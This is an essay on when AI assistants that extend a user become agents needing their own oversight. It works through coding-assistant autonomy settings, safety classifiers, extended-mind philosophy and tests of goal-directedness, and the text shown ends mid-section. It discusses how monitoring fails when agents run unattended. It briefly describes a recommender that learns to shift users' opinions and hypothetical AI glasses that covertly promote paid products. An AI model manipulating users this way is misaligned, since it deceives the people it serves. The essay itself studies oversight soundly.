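# When a System That Augments a Person Becomes an Agent Needing Its Own Oversight

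## Extending a person, acting as an agent, and the three questions that depend on the difference

Computer systems that help people with intellectual work differ in how much of the work they take over. A navigation app proposes a route, but the driver still drives. A writing aid suggests a word, and the writer decides whether to keep it. Other systems take an instruction, work out the steps and carry them out, sometimes for hours or while the person who gave the instruction is asleep. Researchers say that navigation apps and writing aids augment, or extend, their users, and they call a system that carries out its own steps an agent. This difference affects how the work can be supervised. An employer can supervise an accountant who uses a calculator by watching the accountant. But watching the person who started an agent may reveal very little, so somebody may have to watch the agent itself.

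### One coding assistant, four settings

A single programming tool can now span this whole range. *Build with AI in VS Code*, the introductory guide to Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code, describes suggestions that appear as the programmer types, an agent that works alongside the programmer, and automations that keep running while the programmer's computer is off. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, covers much of the same range. Together, the two products provide four settings of a coding assistant.

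At setting 1, the assistant suggests a line to complete the code. The suggestion appears at the cursor as dimmed text, which Visual Studio Code's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* calls "ghost text". The program does not change until the programmer accepts the suggestion.

At setting 2, the assistant edits files and runs commands, and the programmer approves each step. Anthropic says Claude Code's Manual mode asks the programmer for approval before most actions that edit a file, run a command or access the network.

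In setting 3, the programmer is still present but no longer approves each step. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, checks actions in the programmer's place. It blocks those that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to stem from hostile text the assistant has read. The programmer can still interrupt the assistant, but that does not undo what it has already done. Anthropic made auto mode the default for its paid individual and team plans in August 2026 and has since extended it to interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason that users had been approving 97% of the prompts, which suggested that many clicked without reading. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code still starts in manual approval, but its *Manage approvals and permissions* describes several ways to loosen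 it. The loosest, Autopilot, approves every action, replies automatically to questions that would otherwise hold up the work, and continues until the agent determines that the task is complete.

At setting 4 the assistant works overnight with nobody present. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives a typical instruction: every night at 2am, take the top bug from the team's issue tracker, attempt a fix, and open a draft for review. The job runs on Anthropic's servers, so the programmer can close the laptop. The assistant can also work outside the code, as in Anthropic's example of a weeknight job that labels new issues, assigns them to colleagues and posts a summary in the team's chat. Whatever the assistant does through the programmer's linked accounts appears under the programmer's name. In the morning the job's history may show no error, but the bug may still not be fixed,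 because the history only shows whether the session reported a failure. The programmer has to read the record of the run to find out.

The underlying model can be the same at every one of these settings. In a Claude Code session, a keyboard shortcut moves the programmer from approving each step to approving none. So whether a system extends the programmer or acts alone depends on the combination of the model, its permissions, and how involved the person is, and can't be judged from "the coding assistant" or its model alone.

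### The terms

An augmenting system is meant to increase what a person can think or do while the person keeps the task, though not necessarily every step of it. In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish enhancement, which alters a person's own functioning, from the help that a mere tool gives. On this view, a calculator is a mere tool because it does the multiplication without improving the user's arithmetic. Their broader term, "intellectual augmentation", covers better decisions and mental performance whether or not the person's own faculties have changed. An accountant using a calculator fits this broader term, since she hands over the multiplication but still chooses which figures to multiply and what to do with the answer.

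An agent is a system that selects actions towards a goal. Calling a system an agent in this sense doesn't imply that it is conscious or can be blamed. Visual Studio Code's *Understand AI agents* says that an agent usually gathers information, acts, evaluates the result, and repeats as needed. Autonomy is the degree to which the system decides and acts before a human has to step in. Separate oversight means monitoring, limits and a named overseer for the system itself, in addition to any supervision of its user. A team that has a colleague review all of a programmer's code is supervising the programmer. It adds separate oversight if it also restricts what the overnight job can access and names someone to read the record of each run.

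A system can augment a person and also be an agent. At setting 2, the assistant already selects its own actions, since it picks which file to open and which command to propose, but the task still belongs to the programmer, who approves every step. The difficulty starts when supervising the person no longer covers what the agent does.

### Three questions, and a guard dog

Arguments about such systems tend to mix up three questions. The first is whether the system is an agent, which depends on how it works. The second is who or what to monitor, a practical question whose answer depends on where monitoring would catch trouble in time. The third is who is responsible when things go wrong, which is a moral and legal question. Answering one does not settle the others. Supervising the user may not be enough even if the assistant is only a tool, and the user may still be to blame even if the assistant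 acted by itself.

A guard dog shows why. It is an agent in the modest sense just given, because it notices an intruder, gives chase and corners him without waiting for an order. Britain's *Guard Dogs Act 1975* prohibits using a guard dog on premises other than farmland and private homes unless a capable handler is present and keeps it under control the whole time, or the dog is secured so that it cannot roam. A person who breaks these rules, such as an owner who lets the dog loose or a handler who wanders off, commits an offence and faces a fine. The dog bears no blame, but somebody still has to watch it directly, because an inspector who spent the night with the owner across town would not learn what the dog was doing.

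The answers can also differ in other ways. Steam boilers have their own inspections, though no one thinks a boiler is an agent, so a thing doesn't have to be an agent to need separate oversight. Being an agent may not be enough to require it, either. A guard dog on a short chain is as much an agent as a loose one, but the Act does not require a handler to stay with the chained dog.

The three questions also get mixed answers for the overnight assistant. It selects actions towards a goal, so it is an agent. Watching the programmer is useless because the programmer is asleep. The vendors' documents support different answers on responsibility. Visual Studio Code's guide tells programmers that they "remain responsible" for deciding which changes reach their code. Anthropic's guide explains that the instruction saved in advance does not count as approval or consent for particular actions during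 the run. An action can therefore go out under the programmer's name at 2am without the programmer's consent to it. Both documents describe how a product works and how its makers expect people to use it, but they do not settle whom a court or a fair-minded colleague ought to blame.

### Symbiosis, augmentation and the autonomous machine

The two ways of thinking about such systems date from the early years of computing. Erler and Müller trace the term "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy and others, and describe the research programme that followed as an attempt to create computer-based agents that can reach goals.

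*Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the psychologist Licklider (1960), is the classic statement of the other ambition. Licklider reported that he logged his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He proposed that computers do that work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses, chose the criteria and judged the results. He distinguished this partnership from the older "mechanically extended man", in which a machine merely extended the operator's arm or eye. He also distinguished it from automation that had fallen short, where the remaining people did what could not feasibly be automated and were "there more to help than to be helped".

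Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to machines alone. He thought the period before then might last 10 years or 500. He also expected the human and machine contributions to blend so completely in many operations that an analyst would struggle to separate them, which matters for anyone who has to supervise such a pair.

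Two years later Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined his subject as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His example is an architect working at a screen with the help of a computer, which he calls the "clerk". The architect checks whether sun glare from the windows could blind a driver on the road outside. The clerk computes that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

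Engelbart wanted to study and improve the whole system formed by a trained human together with language, methods and artifacts. Some processes in that system happen entirely within the human, some run in an artifact without human intervention, and most mix the two. He used the term "executive capability" for planning, selecting and supervising which process comes next. He recommended computer programming as the first task to augment, and his terms describe the coding assistant rather well. At setting 1, the programmer has all of the executive capability and gets a line of text from the assistant. At setting 4, the programmer exercises that capability once, by writing the instruction, and the system does the rest of the planning and selecting until morning.

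In the 1960s, McCarthy wanted to replace human intelligence with machine intelligence, while Engelbart wanted to augment it, according to Metro Silicon Valley's *Man and Machine*, an article on the technology reporter John Markoff's history of the field. McCarthy's Stanford AI Laboratory and Engelbart's Augmentation Research Center were each about a mile from Stanford University, according to Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting*, an interview with Markoff. Today's assistants draw on both traditions. In *Self++*, the design researcher Piumsomboon (2026) starts from Licklider and Engelbart and describes the resulting problem as how to gain the benefits of delegation without losing authorship. He warns of "blurred agency", in which users can no longer tell where their own intentions end and the system's suggestions begin. This concern applies even to the dimmed text suggestions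 that appear at the cursor as a person types.

### Tool or assistant

One current view is that AI is always a tool. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) rejects descriptions of AI as either a competitor to humans or a collaborator. She argues that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, and that machines currently can do none of this. Calling AI a collaborator therefore wrongly puts people and artifacts on the same level. She also objects to calling it a competitor, because this takes agency away from people and gives it to machines or, more accurately, to those who design and control them. In her view, the person is the agent and uses AI to reach an outcome set by the person's own purposes.

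Margaryan cites Licklider as an early theorist of human-machine collaboration, but reads him a little loosely. She gives the goal-setting role to "mechanically extended man", a phrase Licklider borrowed from North for the arrangement he was trying to get beyond. Licklider's remark about people who serve the machine concerned failed automation, which he said was not symbiosis.

The rival view is that the newer systems are agents acting on a user's behalf. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study written mostly by researchers at Google, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define an agent as something able to perceive and act upon an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way. Their example is an assistant that books a restaurant table by asking what food the user likes, checking the calendar, searching the web, returning with options and filling in the booking form. Unlike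 a calculator or a translator, which performs its task in a predetermined way, the assistant draws on general abilities to reach whatever goal the user has named. They deny that such a system is merely an external part of the user's mind, like a notebook that stands in for a failing memory, because the assistant, unlike a notebook, can act in ways that its user, its developer or society did not expect. They nonetheless think its autonomy should be "bounded", meaning that it should plan and act within the scope of the user's goals and not pursue its own.

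Much of this disagreement is about the word "agent". Gabriel and colleagues say they are not claiming that assistants have beliefs or desires, or that they are agents in the way humans are. They also say they chose their definition for its usefulness in ethical and social analysis, rather than taking it from ordinary speech. Margaryan could accept every fact in the restaurant example and still not call the assistant an agent. Both sides want the human to set the goals.

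The remaining difference is over where to look. The tool view directs attention to the people who design, govern and use AI, and it guards against the real abuse of blaming the machine. But Margaryan writes that AI *should* remain firmly under human control, a demand that would be unnecessary for a hammer. The demand makes sense only if people can lose control, and the tool view does not by itself explain what control means at 2am. Gabriel and colleagues allow that a system can go wrong while its user does nothing wrong. Their contrast with predetermined tools is less helpful at the lower settings. Ghost text comes from a language model and is not predetermined in the way a calculator's answer is, but it does nothing until the programmer accepts it.

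So neither label determines when the coding assistant needs its own overseer. Writers have proposed more definite tests: how closely the system is bound up with its user's thinking, whether it has goals, what it can do without a human step, whether the human's veto works, and what the human still adds. The sections below apply each test to the same four settings, from a suggested line of code to an overnight run.

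## Being part of the user's mind

Gabriel and colleagues contrasted their AI assistants with a notebook that stands in for a failing memory. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) used the same example to argue that things outside a person's body can be parts of that person's mind. This argument suggests a test for when a system needs separate oversight. Whoever supervises a person already supervises the parts of that person's mind, so a tool that is part of the mind would need no overseer of its own, but a system outside it might.

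### Otto's notebook

The philosopher Gertler divides the argument into two parts, one about mental processing and a more contentious one about beliefs. The part about processing uses the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine rotating a shape or press a button to rotate it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite calculations by Kirsh and Maglio that a quarter turn takes about a second mentally and about 0.3 seconds with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to put it in place.

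Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They think the implant's rotations would clearly count as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job. The only obvious difference is that it lies outside the skull, which can't settle a dispute about whether the skull matters. Their rule, which became known as the parity principle, is that if something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of the person's thinking. The object must also be reliably coupled to the person, meaning that the two affect each other and the object is generally there when the person needs it.

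The part about beliefs compares two people. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. The argument runs as follows:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because most of what people believe sits unused in memory.
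2. Stored information counts as a belief because of the part it plays in guiding what a person does, and it can play that part from outside the body.
3. The address in the notebook does for Otto what the address in memory does for Inga.
4. So Otto, too, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers defend the third step against several objections. One is that someone could steal Otto's notebook, and they reply that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Another is that Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, and they reply that nobody thinks Inga's beliefs vanish when she falls asleep.

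Clark and Chalmers don't think every notebook is part of its owner's mind, and they list four relevant features of Otto's. He rarely acts on a matter without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant. He can easily get at the information in it. He automatically endorses what he reads, and each entry is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They call the last feature arguable, since people may acquire some beliefs through subliminal perception. The fewer of these features a case has, the less clearly it involves a belief. A guidebook that someone consults once doesn't count, and in 1998 they thought the internet was likely to lack several of the features for most users.

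Past endorsement is hard for generative AI to meet, because nobody can have endorsed a line of code before the assistant produced it. Ghost text at setting 1 does well on availability and easy access, but programmers differ in whether they endorse it automatically. An overnight run at setting 4 does badly on all four features, because the programmer is asleep and can't consult or endorse anything.

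Clark and Chalmers extend the conclusion from beliefs to the self. They regard Otto himself as a combination of organism and notebook, and suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

### The pencil and the mathematician

Critics reply that something can be connected to a mind without being part of it. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa illustrate this with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." They call the alleged mistake of treating a connected thing as a part the coupling–constitution fallacy. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind but quotes another of their examples, in which the neurons that lead into a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it.

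In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa also accuse their opponents of neglecting the "mark of the cognitive", or what makes a process cognitive. As Piredda describes their proposal, cognitive processes involve representations that have meaning by themselves, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people read it that way. These processes also work through particular mechanisms, such as human short-term memory, which typically holds five to seven letters. Adams and Aizawa accept that such processes could occur outside a brain, but think they rarely do in practice.

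Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that coupling makes the pencil part of a system that thinks, without making the pencil itself think. He considers the pencil by itself neither cognitive nor non-cognitive. Piredda adds that an animal's memory may lack the quirks of human memory and still be memory, so features typical of human brains can't be a requirement. She more or less accepts the charge that the theory uses close coupling to decide where a mind ends, but she sees this as what the theory proposes rather than an error in reasoning. To limit the risk of counting far too many things as parts of minds, she requires the coupling to be reliable and to form a loop, in which something the person produces, such as a written note, comes back as input to further thinking.

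Piredda's loop fits setting 1, where the programmer types, the suggestion changes and she types on, but not setting 4, where nothing comes back until morning. Adams and Aizawa's insistence on looking inside the object matters for oversight even if Clark is right about minds. A supervisor loses little by watching only the mathematician, because a pencil does nothing by itself. But a language model does a great deal between the user's input and its output, and somebody has to know how that can go wrong.

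### The extended person and the team

Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, adapted the theory to AI. They define a cognitive extender as something outside the body, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person so that it improves their thinking, and whose whole benefit disappears when it is absent. Losing it can even leave the person worse off than before they had it, because their own skill may have weakened while they relied on it. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI.

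Their notation distinguishes arrangements that people easily confuse. A[E] is person A extended by E, and counts as one individual. A + E is a collective of two. A ← E means that E has replaced or overridden A. Another symbol is for a person who has internalised what E does and so no longer needs it.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation as their example. Someone who gives a whole text to a translation program and collects the result has outsourced the translating, which amounts to A ← E for that task. If she studies the result and learns elegant solutions she can use unaided, she has internalised a skill. She becomes A[E] if she regularly works with the program interactively, learns where it fails and corrects what makes no sense. They expect that, if she knows a little of both languages, she will translate much better this way than she or the program could alone. They don't give a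 translation example for A + E, but one would be a translator and an independent system that split the chapters between them and revised each other's work.

The coding assistant covers a similar range. Accepting or rejecting suggestions while typing resembles interactive translation, and the overnight run resembles sending off the whole text. The two differ in how tightly the person and the system work together. The disappearance of the benefit doesn't distinguish them, because a programmer who cancels the nightly job also loses its benefit. Setting 2 could fit either description. A programmer who reads each proposed command and steers the next one is close to A[E], while one who just lets the assistant work has nearly outsourced the job.

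Hernández-Orallo and Vold call the tool's lack of autonomy "crucial" to seeing its use as an extension of the user's mind rather than as collaboration. They hold that intelligence and autonomy are separable. An online translation service supplies an ability but has no task of its own, and people can build it into whatever they are doing. A system that takes on a task and works out how to do it supplies more than an ability and is closer to a colleague.

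Clark and Chalmers set no such condition. They allowed that a person's beliefs might be embodied in a spouse, a secretary or an accountant, given enough trust, reliance and access. The stricter rule is better for oversight, because an accountant may hold all of a client's beliefs about her taxes and still embezzle her money, and an investigator who watched only the client would miss it. But under the stricter rule, being part of the user's mind can't serve as a test by itself, because a supervisor must already know how much the system does on its own to apply it.

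### The user who checks

*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always has an AI navigation app on. She is very good at getting around the city, but would have hardly any navigation skill without the app. As long as everything seems to go well, she doesn't question its instructions, just as Otto doesn't check his notebook against a map.

The classical conditions for an extended mind include automatic endorsement, meaning that the user trusts what the resource provides without checking it, but safe use of a fallible language model rules this out. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models expressed high confidence whether or not they were right. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but users who can't tell which answers are wrong still have reason to check them when an error would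 be serious. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used language model fails the conditions: "it is consulted, not extended". They prefer the term "AI extenders" because Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition doesn't require automatic endorsement.

This conflict makes it hard to use the idea of the extended mind to decide what needs an overseer. Suppose two drivers use the same navigation app, and the first checks it against the road signs while the second follows it without checking. If automatic endorsement is what makes a tool part of the mind, the app is part of only the second driver's mind. A rule that exempted such tools from separate oversight would then exempt the app only for the driver who doesn't check it.

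A user may think with a well-supervised model rather than only consult it. Margondai and colleagues are right about beliefs, since a line of code that the programmer hasn't yet accepted isn't something she believes to be correct, however often she uses the assistant. But Clark and Chalmers used automatic endorsement, along with the other features of Otto's notebook, to explain when stored information counts as a belief. Their only requirement for processing was reliable coupling. The Tetris player rotates a shape to see whether it fits, and if it doesn't, she rotates it again. In the same way, a programmer may think with an assistant while rejecting half of what it suggests. Checking is part of how she thinks with it, just as correcting the program is part of how the extended translator translates.

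Endorsement can also vary with the kind of output. Clark and Chalmers noted that people may rely on each other in this way within specific domains, and they can rely on software similarly. A programmer might accept a closing bracket without a thought but study every line that handles passwords. Endorsement can also change over time. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve nearly all the prompts they see, so a programmer at setting 2 may check at first but come to endorse automatically, like the taxi driver. Margondai and colleagues regard automatic endorsement as the main way human–AI teams fail. The experiments on this are covered below, in the discussion of the human veto.

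A model can be part of a person's thinking if it is actually well supervised, but calling it "extended" doesn't guarantee that it is.

### Suggestions that shape what a person intends

Clark still holds that people extend their minds with technology, and he now includes generative AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he calls it "our basic nature" to build hybrid thinking systems that draw on non-biological resources. He argues that recognising this should change how people think about the threats and promises of AI. In *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), he, Smart and Clowes apply the idea to the AI itself. They present Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about the extended mind by looking up passages in an external store of Clark's works. The store serves as the model's notebook, and they ask whether the model too might count as an extended system.

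Otto's notebook never proposes an entry, though. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that systems that do propose things need a new category. In their example, a conference speaker calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't find the word for what is wrong with his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it as the missing word and finishes the sentence. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo ask what happens when an AI system makes such offers all the time.

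They call the result "midtended" cognition because it falls between what a person intends from within and what a tool extends from outside. They define it as occurring when a generative system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally creates something, while the person keeps some sense of being its author. They say that programmers who make heavy use of code completion already do this in part. Exchanging complete products, such as a request for an image and the finished image, counts as conversation, whereas midtended cognition works on a finer scale, for instance word by word. On this account, setting 1 involves the assistant more deeply in the programmer's intentions than setting 4 does, even though the assistant does far less in setting 1.

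Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue against simply calling such a system part of an extended mind, because older theories assume that only the person generates anything purposeful. On that assumption, a tool that feels smoother to use is responding more directly to its user. Their counterexample is a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements. The game may flow without interruption, but the racket is anticipating the player and intervening in ways the player doesn't fully notice. They also reject the comparison with a human partner, because today's systems lack genuine autonomy and understanding.

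Another of their examples shows the risk. A diner hesitates over the wine, and a voice in her AI glasses whispers the name of a white that suits the fish, the hot day and her taste. She orders it. She might have picked it herself, but she might also have picked either of two others on the list, and this one's producer has paid for promotion. In this fictional case, it is hard to see how watching the diner would reveal the problem, since she would honestly report that she chose the wine. Somebody would have to inspect the glasses and the company's contracts, or compare the suggestions that many diners received. The same would be true of a coding assistant that quietly favoured one company's paid services in its dimmed suggestions.

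A system can therefore need separate oversight even at setting 1, where it takes no action without the user. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo stress that the developer controls how such a system adapts to a person, so a close fit with her tastes may hide someone else's aims. Oliveira (2025), in *Repensando as interações humano-IA por meio da mantenabilidade*, also worries that AI may shift people's objectives and choices, and proposes "maintainability" as a condition, beyond trust and easy access, for counting AI as part of the mind.

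### Extenders and moral agency

An extender may also affect whether others can fairly hold its user responsible. Telakivi and colleagues illustrate this with Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies and disturbs his teammates during attacks of anxiety. His coach praises him when he manages to stay calm and blames the condition when he doesn't. Then he gets a smartwatch that detects the physical signs of an attack and reminds him to take calming steps. His behaviour improves, and his teammates say he is like a different person. He might now deserve less credit, because staying calm takes less effort, or the same credit, because he always meant well.

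Telakivi and colleagues approach such questions through three conditions of moral agency. A moral agent can make free choices, can deliberate about what to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on that deliberation. They describe six imaginary users. In three cases the extender supplies a condition the user lacked, and in the other three it takes away one the user had.

| Condition | The extender supplies it | The extender takes it away |
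|---|---|---|
| Free choice | A "smart" shirt helps Mari control her impulses | A planning app gradually takes over Reko's daily decisions |
| Moral deliberation | A helmet tells Riku what other people are feeling | A memory aid gives Jari false memories, and he reasons from them |
| Motivation to act | A device lifts Lisa's mood and suggests when to act | A "moral enhancer" gives Sari prompts that stop feeling like her own |

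Telakivi and colleagues hold Mari, Riku and Lisa responsible for what they do with their extenders, but think nobody can judge Reko, Jari and Sari as before. They also draw the boundary of the person differently for the two groups, counting Mari's shirt as part of the moral agent but Reko's app as an outside force that suppresses him. They defend this difference by distinguishing what makes up a process of thinking from what makes up an agent, so an app could be part of Reko's thinking without being part of him as a moral agent.

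The separation is reasonable, but it makes "part of the person" less useful for deciding who is responsible. Whether a device belongs to the moral agent depends on whether it helps or harms the capacities that make someone responsible. An investigator would have to examine those capacities first, and deciding whether the device is part of the person would then add little. Telakivi and colleagues accept that the answer varies from case to case and that either the user or the designer may be responsible. In Reko's case, they think it matters whether he chose the app knowing the risks.

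Reko's app worked well at first and took over his choices only later, so a check on the day he installed it would have found nothing wrong. Telakivi and colleagues think Ilari's watch lets him express his full moral agency. If so, his coach has less reason to excuse him for bullying while he is wearing it. If the watch failed to warn him, his coach would again have reason to excuse him, and the manufacturer would face questions.

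### Supervising the extended person

If a tool is part of its user, the thing to monitor is A[E], the person with the tool in use. An employer who wants to know how well a programmer works at setting 1 should look at the code she produces with the assistant on, because that is the code the company will run. Hernández-Orallo and Vold raise the same issue for exams and job interviews. They also warn that if only A[E] is tested, people may become vulnerable when an extender fails or is removed. The taxi driver's employer should therefore also know how she copes when the app fails. Monitoring extended people this closely reduces their privacy, which a later section discusses.

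In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that people should design the human and the AI as a single unit in which each keeps the other in check, and that constraining AI as an external system can't provide safety. Their proposals include having AI systems justify their answers and signal uncertainty. They also argue that AI shapes a person's attention before conscious thought begins, at a stage that conventional oversight can't reach.

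Their measures could help at setting 1, where the programmer is there to read a justification, but at setting 4 the programmer is asleep. Even at setting 1, a developer can update a model overnight, changing part of many thousands of extended people at once. Someone testing the model itself could find the change even if none of them notices it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold seem to have anticipated this, since they recommend certifying extenders with particular attention to what happens when an extender changes or stops working.

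Responsibility works the same way as monitoring. The extended person remains in control and so plausibly answers for the result. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that this may dilute the developer's responsibility, since manufacturers can shift it to the user, as software licences usually do. Companies would also have a reason to present their systems as extenders. Where the rules forbid an autonomous system or require a human in the loop, a company could place a person in front of much the same system and call the pair an extended human. Hernández-Orallo and Vold therefore advise regulators not to regulate only autonomous systems.

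They ask who is responsible when a doctor extended by a diagnosis system makes a mistake, and who is responsible when a fully automated system makes one. People would hold the hospital that installed the automated system or the company that built it responsible. The extended doctor's diagnosis is the doctor's own, so on this criterion the doctor is responsible for it.

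## Having goals

Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguished an extender from something closer to a colleague partly by whether the system has a task of its own. This suggests another test, under which a system is a separate agent when the best explanation of its behaviour is that it is pursuing an aim. A calculator wouldn't count, because nobody explains its answers by what it is trying to achieve. Applying the test requires a way to tell whether something has aims, and the main proposals disagree even about whether a thermostat does.

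### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone who predicts in this way takes the intentional stance. The alternatives are the physical stance, which bases predictions on a thing's physical make-up, and the design stance, which assumes that it will do what its makers designed it to do. According to *Dennett's Ark*, a London Review of Books review of one of his books, people take the design stance towards a computer, but Dennett sometimes took the intentional stance even towards a thermostat.

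The design stance is usually enough to predict the dimmed suggestions at setting 1, since the tool continues whatever the programmer has typed. At setting 4, nobody could predict the assistant's next step by studying its billions of parameters. A programmer would do better to assume that it wants to fix the bug and believes the fault is in the login code. On that assumption, it will probably open the login file next.

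Ten years later, Dennett's *True Believers* described two views of what such a belief is. Having a belief could be an objective fact about what is inside a person, like having a virus, or it could depend on interpretation, more like having style or talent. Dennett thought the intentional stance picks out real patterns in behaviour. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he wrote that anyone who lacked the stance would find some ordinary predictions about people "marvelous and inexplicable", however well they had charted the physical events.

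A supervisor can leave that dispute open, because she mainly needs to predict what the system will do. The bigger problem is that it is easy to ascribe aims to things that have none. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves just as it would if it wanted to stop the water.

### Acting differently if actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the rock to motivate a stricter, causal test. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A profit-maximising firm passes this test because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. The rock fails because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

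The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading only 75% of the time. Heading right therefore gets it the cheese in 70% of trials (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it starts heading left. Experimenters can also test what the mouse wants by making its chance of getting the cheese independent of where it ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

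A thermostat alone fails this test. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) the same way, because the finished system no longer adapts but retraining would have produced a different one. They think anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour often has to include the creation process. The test then becomes whether the makers or the training would have produced a system that acts differently if its actions had affected the world differently.

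The table applies the test to a line-completion tool whose model stays fixed after training and to a coding agent.

| Step | Line-completion tool | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an action and an outcome | The line it suggests, and whether the programmer accepts it | The commands it runs, and whether a failing test passes |
| Change how the action affects the outcome | Programmers start rejecting long suggestions | The command that used to solve the problem stops working |
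| Give the system a chance to find out | It gets no information about the change | It runs the command and reads the error message |
| See whether it acts differently | It keeps suggesting long lines | It tries another command |
| Make the outcome independent of the action | There is no adaptation to explain | If the test will pass anyway and the agent knows this, it stops trying commands |

The completion tool fails the test when considered without its training. If the developer trained it to get its suggestions accepted, it passes with its training included, because that training would then have favoured shorter lines. The coding agent passes even without its training, but only if an investigator tests the run as a whole. Its model's parameters are as fixed as the completion tool's, but its commands change in response to the results of earlier ones.

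Under the causal test, any aim the completion tool has therefore comes from its training, so somebody has to look at what the developer rewarded. Kenton and colleagues show how easily the choice of reward can go wrong with a content recommender. Other researchers had proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers build that model from past clicks, the way people's opinions respond to recommendations still affects what the system learns to recommend. The recommender may then influence people in a goal-directed way even though it only makes suggestions.

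Kenton and colleagues also applied their procedure to a human and a robot with a shared goal, and it assigned all the decisions to one agent. They regard this as an error and hope to correct it. The procedure distinguishes agents by their goals, so an assistant that fully shared the programmer's goal would not count as a separate agent, however much it did on its own. This makes the procedure a poor guide to oversight, because even an assistant that fully shares the programmer's goal can break something while the programmer is asleep.

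### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The investigator first names a possible goal and expresses it as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. She then considers imaginary agents that pursue this goal with every degree of competence, and that are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the most accurate of these agents predicts the system's choices than random guessing does. In simplified notation:

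MEG = maxᵦ E[ Σ ( ln Pᵦ(choice | situation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here n is the number of options, and Pᵦ is the probability that an imaginary agent would make the same choice as the system. β sets how strongly the imaginary agent favours options with higher utility. For a single decision, Pᵦ is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so an agent with β = 0 chooses at random. E averages over the system's behaviour, and Σ sums over its decisions. The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural.

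Suppose a system has two options, worth +1 and −1, and picks the better one 90% of the time. The imaginary agent that best predicts its behaviour also picks the better option 90% of the time, which corresponds to β = ln 3, or about 1.10. The average log-probability of that agent's predictions is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.33. A coin-flip model gets ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The system's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always did so would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score zero. A system that picked the worse option 90% of the time would also score 0.37, because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident.

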